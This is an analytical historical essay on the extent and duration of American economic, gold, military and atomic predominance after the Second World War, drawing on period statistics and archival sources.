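- **Coal:** Most European mines escaped serious damage, but wartime managers had overworked them and neglected repairs. Germany had also used forced labourers in the mines, and they left when the war ended. European hard coal output in late 1945 was about 60 per cent of its 1938 level.
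- **Coke:** Steelworks needed particular grades of coal to make coke, and the shortage held output below capacity in France, Italy and Austria.
- **Transport:** Armies had wrecked bridges, ports and marshalling yards. Railways recovered quickly, and by mid-1947 most carried more freight than before the war, but many ran on temporary bridges with worn-out wagons.
- **Parts and materials:** Germany had been almost the only source of high-quality silica bricks for lining furnaces, so its collapse held back steelmakers elsewhere.

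These shortages made each other worse. Hungry miners dug less coal, and without coal, fertiliser plants could not make the nitrogen that farmers needed to grow more food. Households and factories burned wood instead of coal, which left less timber for pit props. The Allies had also agreed to limit industrial production in Germany, though western German output was still below the limit in mid-1947.

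The speed of recovery is further evidence that much of the plant had survived. Dutch industrial output rose from 36 per cent of its prewar level in the third quarter of 1945 to 89 per cent in the last quarter of 1946, and Belgian output rose from 35 to 81 per cent over the same period. Neither country could have rebuilt most of its factories in fifteen months while steel and machinery were scarce.

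How long the American lead could last depended partly on whether other countries' factories were idle or destroyed. A country can restart an idle mill once coal arrives, but it may need years to replace a destroyed one. Ships, livestock and railway wagons were among the losses that were slow to replace. In Poland, the occupiers had cut as much timber as the country would normally fell in seventeen years.

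### What other countries could buy only from the United States

American exports came to 9.5 billion dollars in 1946, which was only about 4 per cent of American GDP but 29 per cent of the world's exports. That share reached a third in the first half of 1947, compared with 14 per cent in 1938. The United States could have lost most of this trade without a large direct loss of national output, but many of its customers could not have bought the goods elsewhere.

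When buyers had "no other supplier", it was usually because the other countries that sold the product had already sold everything they could spare. Before the war, for example, Europe was a net exporter of coal, and Britain's net exports alone were about 41 million tonnes a year. By 1947 British net exports had almost disappeared. European coal imports from the United States rose from 5.9 million tonnes in 1945 to 17 million in 1946 and more than 30 million in 1947.

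Those 30 million tonnes were only about 6 per cent of the coal available in Europe outside the Soviet Union, but more than half of the 57 million tonnes of net imports by the region's coal-importing countries. Poland, the main alternative supplier, had net exports of 24.5 million tonnes, of which 10 million probably went to the Soviet Union. Western European buyers could not have quickly replaced American coal with Polish coal. They paid around 20 dollars a tonne for American coal, including freight, or some 600 million dollars a year, when many were already short of dollars.

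Very little American coal was the kind that steelworks needed for coke, so France and Luxembourg still depended on German supplies. American predominance in total output was therefore of limited help to buyers who needed this grade.

Food had more suppliers, including Canada, Argentina and Australia, which all exported grain. But world food production in 1947/48 was 7 per cent below its prewar level, with nearly 10 per cent more people to feed. Europe's harvest of grain and potatoes, excluding the Soviet Union's, had fallen from 250 million tonnes before the war to 178 million in 1947, while American farm output was almost 30 per cent above its prewar level. The United Nations expected exportable supplies of bread grains, rice and fats to fall short of importers' needs in 1948/49 even if the weather was good.

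Buyers depended on American machinery partly because Germany had disappeared from the market. In 1936 Germany had supplied 29.6 per cent of the world's machinery exports, the United States 28.2 per cent and Britain 21.1 per cent. After the war Britain was the main alternative to the United States, but customers could face a long wait. European makers of power-station equipment were quoting delivery times of two to five years. European factories made light and medium tractors but no heavy ones, which planners expected to import from overseas for at least the next few years.

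The United Nations thought that surplus German stocks might meet some of the need for general-purpose machine tools. The American advantage was greatest in specialised machines and in goods that buyers needed immediately.

The shipping shortage was the first of these to ease. At the end of the war, Europe's merchant fleets had 61 per cent of their 1939 tonnage. By the autumn of 1947 the American government had approved the sale of 1,074 war-built ships to foreign operators, and European yards were busy. About 66 million tons of shipping were available worldwide, not counting the American reserve. Experts thought 58 million tons would have been enough for prewar traffic, and the volume of world exports in early 1947 was almost exactly the same as in 1938. Tankers remained scarce, and countries without ships still had to pay foreigners for freight, but the United States no longer had the leverage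 that a general shortage of ships had given it in 1945.

Coal, food and heavy equipment remained scarce into 1948, and European governments were making recovery plans that ran to 1951. By 1950 the position in manufactured goods had changed greatly. In United Nations figures, which exclude the centrally planned economies, the United States had 51 per cent of manufacturing output but only 21.7 per cent of manufactured exports. Britain had 8.9 per cent of the output and 21.9 per cent of the exports. The American export figure omits a "special category" of goods that included military equipment, so the true American share was higher.

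West Germany's share of manufactured exports rose from 6.1 per cent in 1950 to 16.9 per cent in 1960, close to the American 18.7 per cent. The United States kept a very large share of the world's factories throughout the 1950s, but it remained the only possible supplier for many foreign buyers for perhaps three to five years, and for less time in the case of ships.

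## How much gold did the United States hold, and was it the world's creditor?

At the end of 1945 the American government held about 60 per cent of the gold in official reserves outside the Soviet bloc, well above the American share of world output. Yet if gold is left out, foreigners owned slightly more in the United States than Americans owned abroad, so the country was a small net debtor. Other governments still went to Washington for money because they needed American goods and could not earn enough dollars to pay for them.

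### The American share

The best record of national gold holdings is a table in the Federal Reserve Board's *Supplement to Banking & Monetary Statistics, Section 14, Gold* (1962). It values gold at 35 dollars an ounce, the price at which the US Treasury traded it with foreign governments. The table starts in December 1945 because many governments had concealed some or all of their gold during the war.

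| End of year | World total (millions of dollars) | United States | International Monetary Fund | All others | American share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 33,300 | 20,083 | – | 13,215 | 60% |
| 1946 | 33,635 | 20,706 | 15 | 12,915 | 62% |
| 1947 | 34,115 | 22,868 | 1,356 | 9,890 | 67% |
| 1948 | 34,525 | 24,399 | 1,436 | 8,690 | 71% |
| 1949 | 35,005 | 24,563 | 1,451 | 8,990 | 70% |
| 1950 | 35,340 | 22,820 | 1,494 | 11,025 | 65% |

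The American share of the world's monetary gold peaked at just under 71 per cent in the middle of 1949. The American lead in output and manufacturing was greatest around 1945, but the country's gold stock was then near its lowest point of the decade, down from 22.8 billion dollars at the end of 1941.

Britain came next in 1945 with 2,476 million dollars, about an eighth of the American figure. Even that overstates Britain's gold, because the British Treasury reported it together with its American and Canadian dollars. France had 1,548 million and Switzerland 1,342 million. Argentina, which had stayed out of the war until its last weeks, had 1,197 million, almost half the British figure.

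Besides the gold the American government owned, the Federal Reserve Banks held 4.3 billion dollars of "earmarked" gold that belonged to foreign governments and central banks. This gold does not count towards the American share, because its owners could sell or remove it. Adding it to the American stock gives 24.4 billion dollars, or 73 per cent of the world total in the table.

### Adding Soviet gold

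The world total excludes the Soviet Union, the rest of Eastern Europe and mainland China. The Soviet Union is the most important omission because it produced a lot of gold and kept its reserves secret.

The Soviet Union held an estimated 1,300 tonnes of gold at the end of 1945, worth around 1.5 billion dollars. This estimate starts from the 1,471.7 tonnes, worth about 1.66 billion dollars, that the state held on 1 February 1948, according to an archival document cited in *The Gold Factor and Soviet Gold Industry during the Stalin Epoch* (Grebenyuk, 2019). It subtracts the output of the two main Soviet mining organisations, which produced a total of 183 tonnes in 1946 and 1947 and perhaps another 8 in January 1948. It then adds back the 32 tonnes that the Soviet government sold to the United States in 1946 for 36 million dollars.

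This figure could be somewhat wrong, because the Soviet government also lent gold to Eastern European countries in 1947 and acquired some from sources other than its own mines. But it fits the estimate of 2,049 tonnes for 1953, which most researchers accept, as Grebenyuk notes. Adding about 100 tonnes of new gold a year to the 1948 figure gives nearly the same result.

American intelligence thought the Soviet stock was much larger. The CIA's *Production, Reserves, and Exports of Soviet Gold* (1957) estimated it at 4 billion dollars that year, with new production of about 175 million a year. Working back from there, and allowing for Soviet sales after 1953, gives about 2.6 billion dollars for the end of 1945.

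| Soviet gold at the end of 1945 | American share of the total |
|---|---|
| Left out | 60% |
| 1.5 billion dollars, from the archival figure | 58% |
| 2.6 billion dollars, from the CIA's estimate | 56% |
| 4 billion dollars, the CIA's figure for 1957 unadjusted | 54% |

Even with the last figure, which is certainly too high for 1945, the United States held more than half. The best estimate is about 58 per cent, or 57 per cent if we allow another half a billion dollars for Eastern Europe and China. The same correction lowers the 1949 peak from 71 to about 67 per cent.

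Based on the archival figure, the Soviet Union had about a thirteenth as much gold as the United States, but perhaps as much as France. It could have used this gold to buy foreign machinery, yet it sold very little between 1946 and 1953. Grebenyuk attributes this to Stalin's belief that the world price might rise. According to the CIA, reparations and goods from Eastern Europe also reduced the need to sell.

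### How the gold arrived, and why some of it left

Most of the American gold had arrived before the United States entered the war. The Treasury's stock grew from $14.5 billion at the end of 1938 to $22.7 billion at the end of 1941. In 1940, net gold imports were $4.7 billion, more than four times what mines outside the Soviet Union produced in a typical year.

The gold that reached the United States before 1939 came mainly because Europeans were moving their savings to New York, rather than as payment for American exports. Keynes (1946), in *The Balance of Payments of the United States*, used official figures to show that the American surplus on trade, services and investment income averaged only 231 million dollars a year between 1930 and 1938. From 1935 to 1937 there was a small deficit.

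After September 1939, payment for goods became a more important source of American gold imports. Britain and France sold gold and foreign investments to get the dollars they needed to buy American aircraft, machine tools and raw materials. Lend-Lease began in March 1941, and net gold imports fell from 4.7 billion dollars in 1940 to 1.0 billion in 1941.

The gold stock then shrank by $2.7 billion during the war. Under Lend-Lease the allies no longer needed to sell gold to buy American weapons. The United States was buying raw materials abroad and paying for troops stationed there, while its factories had few civilian goods to sell in return. Foreign governments accumulated dollars and exchanged some for gold. In 1945 the Latin American republics bought a net $473 million of gold from the Treasury.

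Most of this gold changed owners but stayed in the vaults of the Federal Reserve Banks. Gold earmarked there for foreign owners grew by 2.1 billion dollars from the end of 1941 to the end of 1945, which accounts for nearly four-fifths of the fall in the American stock.

Foreigners' bank balances in the United States also grew, from $3.5 billion at the end of 1941 to $6.4 billion in October 1945. Keynes added these balances to earmarked gold and marketable securities and found that foreigners had about $15 billion in fairly liquid American assets, about $9 billion more than at the end of 1938. He complained that British commentators had largely overlooked this.

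### Was the United States a debtor?

John Maynard Keynes, who had led the British side in the 1945 loan talks, wrote an article that appeared after his death in April 1946. He wrote it partly to calm fears in Britain that the United States would sell far more to the world than it bought. He thought the "most prevalent delusion" among those who were worried concerned the strong American position as a creditor.

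His evidence was a preliminary table from the Department of Commerce for 31 December 1945. Rearranged to put similar items side by side, it looks like this:

| Billions of dollars | American assets abroad | Foreign assets in the United States | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct investment | 7.0 | 2.3 | +4.7 |
| Shares and bonds | 1.9 | 4.6 | −2.7 |
| Long-term claims of the American government | 2.7 | – | +2.7 |
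| Other long-term | 1.0 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| **All long-term** | **12.6** | **7.5** | **+5.1** |
| Short-term, private | 0.3 | 4.5 | −4.2 |
| Short-term, official | 0.1 | 3.1 | −3.0 |
| **All short-term** | **0.4** | **7.6** | **−7.2** |
| **Total** | **13.0** | **15.1** | **−2.1** |

Direct investment means businesses that the investor controls, such as an American company's mine in Chile or factory in Canada. Americans owned three times as much of it abroad as foreigners owned in the United States. But foreigners held 7.6 billion dollars of short-term assets in the United States, in bank deposits, short-term government securities and banknotes, while Americans had hardly any such assets abroad. Like a bank, the United States was a long-term creditor and a short-term debtor.

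Like a bank, the United States earned money in that position, receiving about 300 million dollars a year more in interest and dividends than it paid out. Keynes explained that foreigners kept much of their money in short-term forms that earned very little interest.

The table leaves out gold, which largely explains the negative total. Suppose that in 1938 a French family moves a million dollars into a New York bank. The Bank of France ships gold to pay for the dollars, and the American Treasury acquires it. The United States now has a million dollars more in gold and owes the family a million dollars, but the table counts only the debt.

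American gold reserves rose by 5.5 billion dollars between the end of 1938 and October 1945, but foreign short-term balances grew as well. Keynes put their growth at about 5.2 billion, nearly enough to cancel the gain in gold. His own table of bank liabilities shows a rise of only 4.4 billion, so he seems to have overstated the point a little. By either figure, foreigners had a claim on most of the gold that the United States had gained.

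Keynes left gold out because it "does not represent an undischarged claim on the rest of the world", meaning that nobody owes its holder anything. Leaving it out makes sense for working out who will have to pay interest to whom. But gold should be included when judging what a government can spend abroad at short notice, and modern statisticians count it as a reserve asset. Adding 20.1 billion dollars of gold turns the deficit of 2.1 billion into a surplus of 18.0 billion, about 8 per cent of American GDP.

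### How reliable is the table?

It is safer to describe the American position as roughly balanced than to call the country a debtor. The recorded net debt was less than 1 per cent of American GDP, and it may reflect how assets were valued. The Department of Commerce valued direct investments at book value, which is roughly what owners had paid for them minus depreciation, but used market prices for most other assets where it could. Americans had much more direct investment than foreigners did, so book values that were too low would make the American position look worse. If direct investments on both sides were really worth 45 per cent more than their book value, the net debt would disappear.

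The Senate Finance Committee's *Foreign Assets and Liabilities of the United States* provides a partial check on the government's claims of 2.7 billion dollars. The National Advisory Council, a committee of American officials that coordinated foreign lending, prepared the report in December 1947. According to the report, Washington had extended 10.3 billion dollars of loans and credits since 1933, of which 9.3 billion dated from 1945 or later, leaving about 1.0 billion from earlier years. The new Lend-Lease credits to Britain, France and the Soviet Union added 1.6 billion on Keynes's figures, for a total of 2.6 billion. The match is only approximate, because borrowers had repaid some of the older loans, but no large recent loan appears to be missing.

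The Department of Commerce did not count the debts that foreign governments still owed the United States from the First World War and its aftermath. In July 1947 these came to about 15.3 billion dollars, including 3.9 billion in unpaid interest. Most of the governments had defaulted after a one-year moratorium on payments ended in 1932, and only Finland had paid anything recently. Counting these debts would have made the United States a net creditor on paper by some 13 billion dollars, even without its gold. The Department was right to leave them out, since nobody expected repayment.

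### Lend-Lease claims

Lend-Lease was potentially a larger claim than all the others combined. The Senate Finance Committee's report puts the total supplied at 47.8 billion dollars, excluding amounts that settlements had converted into ordinary credits. If the American government had demanded full repayment, the world would have owed it about a fifth of America's annual GDP.

The United States asked for repayment of very little of its Lend-Lease aid. Britain agreed on 6 December 1945 to pay 650 million dollars, a sum the Commerce table already includes. France received a credit of 575 million dollars and the Soviet Union one of 400 million. Together these amounts were about 3 per cent of the Lend-Lease total, and they mostly covered civilian goods and supplies with some peacetime use, rather than weapons already used up.

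Some Lend-Lease accounts took years to settle. The White House's *Thirty-second Report to Congress on Lend-Lease Operations* (1951) announced final settlement agreements with Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico, and said that Bolivia, Ecuador and El Salvador had paid off what they owed. The Soviet wartime account was still open, and formal talks about it had resumed only in January 1951.

At the end of 1945, the world therefore owed the United States less than is usually assumed. Americans had supplied an enormous quantity of goods, but their government wrote off most of the cost. After the settlements, Britain owed far less to the United States than to its own empire.

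### Britain's debts

Much of Britain's wartime borrowing took the form of "sterling balances", which were deposits and short-term British government securities that other countries held in London. For example, India supplied food, cloth and soldiers and received pounds that it could not freely spend. These balances grew from less than £0.5 billion in 1939 to about £3.4 billion in the middle of 1945, or $13.5 billion at the official exchange rate. India and Egypt were among the largest creditors. Britain also sold about £1.1 billion of foreign investments during the war, which reduced its future income from abroad.

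Both Britain and the United States owed foreigners a great deal of money at short notice, but their ability to pay was very different.

| Billions of dollars, 1945 | Official reserves | Short-term debts to foreigners | Reserves for each dollar of debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20.1 | 7.6 | 2.64 |
| Britain | 2.5 | 13.5 | 0.18 |

If every foreign holder of dollars had asked for gold, the United States could have paid them all and still had $12.5 billion in gold. Britain could have paid less than a fifth of its creditors. It avoided having to pay them by denying most of them convertibility, the right to exchange their pounds for dollars or gold.

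That restriction protected Britain's reserves but made its creditors poorer in practice. An Indian importer who wanted an American locomotive could not simply buy it with India's pounds. Much of the world's wartime saving was in pounds, which bought British goods, and British factories had few to spare. The United States also restricted some foreign-owned dollars. In 1941 it froze assets belonging to most of continental Europe, and a later count put the frozen property at 8.5 billion dollars. The United States therefore had some control over when its own creditors could use their money.

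### How a net debtor could lend

By January 1946 the American government had approved or proposed $17.5 billion of foreign lending and aid, according to a National City Bank list that Keynes reproduced. This was more than foreigners' total investment in the United States.

| Commitment | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Proposed loan to Britain (new money) | 3,750 |
| Export-Import Bank, a government lender | 3,500 |
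| World Bank subscription | 3,175 |
| International Monetary Fund subscription | 2,750 |
| Relief through the United Nations | 2,700 |
| Lend-Lease credits to Britain, France and the Soviet Union | 1,625 |

A net debtor could lend abroad because a country lends out of what it produces and does not need to hold a surplus of foreign assets already. When the Export-Import Bank lent a European government the price of a turbine, the dollars went to an American manufacturer. The United States gave up a turbine in return for a promise to pay, and its gold stock did not change.

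The gold stock grew during the heaviest lending. The United States bought gold worth 5.1 billion dollars from foreign countries between 1946 and 1948, and even after paying 688 million into the International Monetary Fund, it held 4.3 billion more in gold at the end of 1948 than at the end of 1945.

Lending on this scale soon made the United States a creditor in Keynes's sense as well, so the belief he attacked as a "delusion" was a reasonable forecast of the position two years later. The British loan alone, once Britain had spent it on American goods, was enough to move the American net position from minus $2.1 billion to plus $1.7 billion. By June 1947 borrowers had used $7.2 billion of American government credits and could still draw $3.1 billion.

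### The dollar shortage

The underlying problem was that, at existing prices and exchange rates, other countries wanted more American goods and services than they could buy with the dollars they earned. People at the time called this the dollar shortage.

American exports of goods and services exceeded imports by nearly 8 billion dollars in 1946 and by more than 11 billion in 1947, about fifty times the average prewar surplus. In 1947 foreigners bought almost 20 billion dollars' worth of American goods and services and sold the United States about 8 billion dollars' worth, which covered roughly 40 percent of their purchases.

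Governments outside the United States and the Soviet bloc had 12.9 billion dollars of gold at the end of 1946. If they had covered the whole gap with gold, they would have run out in thirteen or fourteen months. They sold the United States 2.9 billion dollars of gold in 1947, about a quarter of that year's gap. They also drew on their dollar balances, but American loans and gifts covered most of the rest. According to the Senate Finance Committee, the American government provided about 6.2 billion dollars in credits and 5.3 billion in relief and other aid in the two years to June 1947.

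Some countries suffered much more than others:

| Gold reserves, millions of dollars | End of 1945 | End of 1948 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (including dollars) | 2,476 | 1,856 | −25% |
| France | 1,548 | 548 | −65% |
| Switzerland | 1,342 | 1,387 | +3% |
| Argentina | 1,197 | 143 | −88% |
| South Africa | 914 | 183 | −80% |
| Belgium | 716 | 624 | −13% |
| Sweden | 482 | 81 | −83% |

Argentina, South Africa and Sweden each lost at least four-fifths of their gold, though none had been invaded or seriously bombed, so war damage cannot be the whole explanation. Their industries and consumers wanted American machinery and cars after years without them. Argentina exported a lot, but it sold much of its meat and grain to Europeans who could not pay in dollars.

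Britain's modest loss understates the strain on its reserves. In 1947 and 1948 it sold 1.1 billion dollars' worth of gold to the United States while also using the American loan, without which its reserves could hardly have lasted.

In principle, a government could also fix a dollar shortage on its own by importing less or devaluing its currency. Some economists argued that the "shortage" simply reflected exchange rates that made American goods too cheap. This argument has some merit, but a devaluation would not have produced more coal or wheat in 1947. It would have made necessary imports more expensive in local money when exporters had little extra to sell. Cutting imports was faster, but the first cuts fell on food, fuel and raw materials because few luxuries were left to cut.

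### Why Keynes expected less trouble

Keynes thought that the dollar was unlikely to become "dangerously scarce" in the next five to ten years. He expected an American surplus on goods of no more than 2 to 3 billion dollars a year on average from 1947. He thought foreigners could pay for this with the 15 billion of liquid assets they already had in the United States, about 13 billion in new American loans, and their gold, of which they could spare upwards of 1 billion a year. Some American experts had told him that the United States was as likely to lose gold as to gain it.

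Instead, the United States gained 2.2 billion dollars' worth of gold in 1947, even after its payment to the Monetary Fund. Keynes was nearly right about American imports of goods, which he expected to be 6 to 8 billion dollars a year once other countries had recovered. They were already close to 6 billion in 1947. But he underestimated exports. The highest estimates he had seen were around 10 or 11 billion a year, and he doubted that even 10 billion would be easy to reach without loans tied to American goods. Exports in 1947 were around 15 billion.

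He saw one weakness in his argument, that the countries with dollars were often not those that needed them. Of the 6.4 billion dollars in foreign bank balances in October 1945, Canada had 1.6 billion, Latin America 1.1 billion and China 0.6 billion. Britain had 0.7 billion and France less than 0.4 billion. A large part of the world total of 15 billion in liquid assets belonged to Canadians and Swiss, and so was of little use to France.

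Judging by the gold figures, the worst of the shortage seems to have lasted about three years, from 1946 to the middle of 1949. When Britain devalued the pound that September, its reserves had fallen to $1.425 billion. By the end of 1950 they had more than doubled to $3.3 billion, helped by American aid and by demand for raw materials after the Korean War began. The United States lost $1.7 billion of gold that year, much of it to Britain. Keynes's forecast was therefore badly wrong for its first three years but more accurate after that.

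The American lead in gold lasted much longer than the shortage. According to the Federal Reserve Board's figures, the United States still had 59 per cent of the total at the end of 1957, almost the same as in 1945, and its share did not fall below half until the second quarter of 1959.

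## How large was the American military lead, with and without the atomic bomb?

In 1945 the United States was far ahead of every other country at sea and in long-range bombing. On land it roughly matched the Soviet Union, but within two years it had fallen well behind. Its atomic monopoly lasted just over four years, but for most of that time it had few bombs and could have used even fewer at short notice.

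### Ships, aircraft and soldiers

The American armed forces had about 12 million members in the summer of 1945 and the Soviet forces had a little over 11 million, but the two had very different strengths.

The US Navy had 6,768 ships in service when Japan surrendered, including 28 fleet and light aircraft carriers and 71 smaller escort carriers. By a common estimate, it owned about 70 per cent of the world's warships over 1,000 tons. Britain had the second-largest navy. The Soviet navy was mainly a coastal and submarine force, and it still had no known carriers around 1950. Time's *Background for War* credited it with about 300 submarines at that time, only 30 to 40 of which had the snorkels, speed and range to travel with a fleet.

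The American lead in long-range aircraft was just as large. American factories built nearly 4,000 B-29 bombers, and no other air force had an aircraft with a similar range in service. Soviet engineers copied the B-29 from aircraft that had made emergency landings in Siberia and first showed the copy publicly in August 1947.

American strength on land fell quickly because voters and soldiers wanted the troops home. When the Army slowed their return in January 1946, soldiers demonstrated from Manila to Frankfurt.

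| | Summer 1945 | Mid-1946 | Mid-1947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American armed forces (millions) | 12.1 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| American naval ships in service | 6,768 | 1,248 | 842 |
| Soviet armed forces (millions) | 11.4 | – | 2.9 (early 1948) |

According to figures that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev published in 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union both demobilised most of their forces after the war, but the Soviet Union still ended up with nearly twice as many people in uniform. Western intelligence had put the Soviet postwar total at 4 million or more. The gap was wider still in Europe, where the number of American troops fell from about 3.1 million when Germany surrendered to fewer than 400,000 a year later.

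The reductions hardly changed the Navy's lead at sea, because it kept hundreds of its retired ships in reserve and no rival was building a fleet to challenge it. The air forces, however, shrank from more than 2 million people to about 300,000. They still had plenty of aircraft but not enough mechanics and trained crews, and at the end of 1946 they considered only two of their fifty or so combat groups fully ready to fight.

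Division counts, a common measure of the imbalance on land, are misleading because many of the Soviet divisions must have been small or incomplete. Loeber (2002) says in *Building the Bombs*, a history of the American weapons plants, that in 1950 the Western alliance had 12 divisions facing an estimated 175 on the Soviet side. If the Soviet Union had 2.9 million people in all its forces, including sailors, pilots and clerks, it had about 16,600 for each of the 175 divisions. The US Army had about 59,000 soldiers for each of its ten divisions that year. Later research suggests that only about a third of the Soviet divisions were at full strength.

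Even so, American planners did not expect to hold the continent. The intelligence estimate behind their 1949 war plan allowed for Soviet forces overrunning Western Europe, most of Italy, Scandinavia and much of the Middle East in about three months.

### The capability index

Political scientists often summarise these strengths with the Composite Index of National Capability. It comes from the Correlates of War project, which J. David Singer started in 1963 to study the causes of war. The index uses six figures for each country:

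- total population
- urban population
- iron and steel production
- energy consumption
- military personnel
- military spending

A country's score is the plain average of its shares of the world total on each measure. The American score was about 38 per cent in 1945, roughly three times the Soviet score, and fell to about 28 per cent by 1950.

The 1945 score is close to the American share of world output at market exchange rates, but this is partly a coincidence. The index averages very high American shares of steel and military spending with only about 6 per cent of world population. Much of the later fall in the score reflects demobilisation. If a country's share of the world's soldiers drops from 40 to 10 per cent, its score falls by 5 points even if its factories make as much as before.

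The index counts all soldiers equally, whether they are conscripts with rifles or trained navigators, and ignores bases, allies and distance. It reflects the atomic bomb only through spending on the Manhattan Project, which developed the bomb for about 2 billion dollars, less than 1 per cent of American war spending. Such an index may be useful for tracking countries over a century or two, but it is a poor guide to whether American forces could have destroyed Soviet industry or defended Paris in 1947.

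### Counting the bombs

Hardly anyone knew how many atomic bombs the United States had. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, complained about this in a 1949 speech and asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes the speech.

Historians now have two sets of figures for the American nuclear stockpile. Gartner's table *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives one, in the reference work Historical Statistics of the United States. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the official count, along with the bombs' combined explosive power in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT).

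| Year | Official count | Historical Statistics | Official total yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 40 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 180 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 260 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1,250 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4,190 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 9,530 |

The gap almost certainly comes from a difference in counting dates, not a dispute about evidence. Each figure in Historical Statistics is the average of two successive official counts, rounded up where necessary. For example, 13 and 50 average 31.5, which rounds up to 32, and 50 and 170 average 110. The pattern holds for every year from 1945 to 1960, so it can't be a coincidence.

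The official counts seem to be mid-year figures. Loeber dates the count of nine to June 1946, and the historian David Rosenberg, who published the early official figures in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1982, gave mid-year dates for 1946 to 1948. The higher numbers also appear in the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, which labels them as year-end figures. Someone evidently estimated each December's stock by averaging the counts from the summers before and after it.

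That method works if the stock grows steadily, but in these years it did not. Several changes that sped up production came late in 1947 or during 1948, so the estimate of 32 for December 1947 is probably too high. The figure of 6 for 1945 averages a count of two with the next summer's nine, but Rosenberg dated the count of two to the end of 1945, so there is no reason to average them.

The official series is therefore the better one, and 13 is the right number for the summer of 1947. The Department of Energy noted in 1993 that the totals for 1945 to 1948 were already public, and its release added those for 1949 to 1961.

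Outsiders could make reasonable guesses about the number of American atomic bombs. *Enough Atom Bombs For Major War*, a newspaper dispatch of June 1949, reported a magazine's estimate of at least 200 to 250. The magazine assumed that plants had produced about 6 pounds of nuclear material a day in 1947 and that each bomb needed about 30 pounds, which meant one bomb every five days. Its estimate was somewhat too high. Other guesses in the same dispatch went up to 1,400, about eight times the true number.

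### From a stock of parts to a usable bomb

Even the official count overstates how many atomic bombs the United States could have dropped on an enemy. The best evidence comes from a meeting on 3 April 1947 that Hewlett and Duncan describe in *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission had taken over the atomic programme from the Army three months earlier. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, brought President Harry Truman a short paper with a blank for the number of bombs and told him the number aloud.

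The number of bombs was probably seven. Truman then read the next sentence: "None of these bombs is assembled." Lilienthal thought the president looked grim and grey. The civilian teams that assembled bombs during the war had since broken up, and the Army had not finished training its own people.

Several things limited the supply of complete bombs. Plutonium came from three deteriorating reactors at Hanford in Washington State, and operators shut one down in 1946 to preserve it. The process for separating plutonium from used fuel wasted a great deal of uranium. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) says that for a time even the remaining production at Hanford seemed at risk.

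Hanford also produced the polonium for the initiators, the small devices that start the chain reaction. Polonium loses half of its radioactivity every 138 days, so after about fourteen months an initiator has only an eighth of its original strength. The United States therefore had to replace some parts of its stored bombs regularly.

The plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee produced plenty of the other bomb material, uranium-235. But the only bomb that used it, the Hiroshima type, was so inefficient that the commission's scientific advisers wanted a new design. By the end of 1947 Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, had cores that combined plutonium with uranium-235. In April and May 1948 it also tested a core suspended inside a gap, which gave 75 per cent more explosive power from the same amount of material. These designs help to explain how the stock grew from 13 to 50 in one year and to 170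 the next.

The bomb was also hard to deliver. The standard model of 1947 weighed about 10,000 pounds, and Rosenberg found that it took 39 men more than two days to assemble. It was too big to load in the ordinary way, so crews lowered it into a pit, rolled the bomber over it and hoisted the bomb into the bomb bay.

An ordinary B-29 could not carry the atomic bomb. According to the National WWII Museum's *Delivering the Atomic Bombs*, Boeing adapted a small number of B-29s, code-named Silverplate, and a special unit, the 509th Composite Group, began training to fly them in December 1944. Through 1948, according to Rosenberg, only about 30 bombers could carry the weapon, all of them in the 509th in New Mexico.

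Those bombers could not fly from New Mexico, or anywhere else in the United States, to the important Soviet cities and back. The B-29 had a radius of about 2,000 miles, so it needed bases in Europe or Asia. Until the much larger B-36 came into service in 1948, the United States, despite its monopoly on the bomb, would have needed another government's permission to launch an atomic attack, most likely Britain's. British air commanders agreed in 1946 to prepare some airfields in eastern England.

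The bomb was still useful before 1948. Two bombs had destroyed two cities, and nobody in Moscow could be sure how many more there were. In a war, the Americans could also have rebuilt the assembly teams within weeks or months. But if the United States had threatened an immediate and decisive attack in 1946 or 1947, it could not have carried it out.

### How many bombs would have been enough?

The Army Air Forces made their first estimate only weeks after Japan surrendered. They assumed that the United States would fight the Soviet Union within ten years and would aim to destroy Soviet industry at the start of the war.

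The planners listed 66 Soviet cities, which they thought produced 95 per cent of the country's aircraft, 97 per cent of its tanks and 45 per cent of its steel. They chose 15 as the most urgent targets. Ten of these needed three bombs each, four needed two and one needed one, for a total of 39. They added 10 bombs for possible enemy bases in the Western Hemisphere and 10 for choke points such as the Suez Canal, which brought the total to 59.

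They also expected to lose 35 per cent of the bombers and guessed that three-quarters of the bombs dropped would land close enough to the target. Only about 48 per cent of the bombs sent would therefore land close enough (0.65 × 0.75), which raised the minimum stock from 59 bombs to 123 (59 ÷ 0.48). The same calculation for all 66 cities starts from 224 bombs and gives a preferred stock of 466.

The study went to General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. Groves (1945), in *Atomic Bomb Production*, replied that the numbers were excessive. He thought that the planners had underestimated the area each bomb would destroy and that a city could stop functioning without being totally destroyed. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, recalculated the numbers assuming one successful bomb per city and got 73 for the minimum and 179 for the full list. Both far exceeded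 the material on hand, which was enough for only one or two bombs.

The official counts can be used to estimate when the stock reached each level, assuming steady growth from one summer to the next. The table includes one later estimate, mentioned in American Diplomacy, that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs.

| Estimate | Bombs needed | Approximate date reached |
|---|---|---|
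| 15 cities, one successful bomb each | 73 | September 1948 |
| Air planners' minimum | 123 | Early 1949 |
| 66 cities, one successful bomb each | 179 | July 1949 |
| Estimate for defeating the Soviet Union | 400 | Spring 1951 |
| Air planners' preferred stock | 466 | Summer 1951 |

The United States thus had the planners' minimum number of bombs for only about half a year before the Soviet Union tested its own. It did not have the number they preferred until two years after that test.

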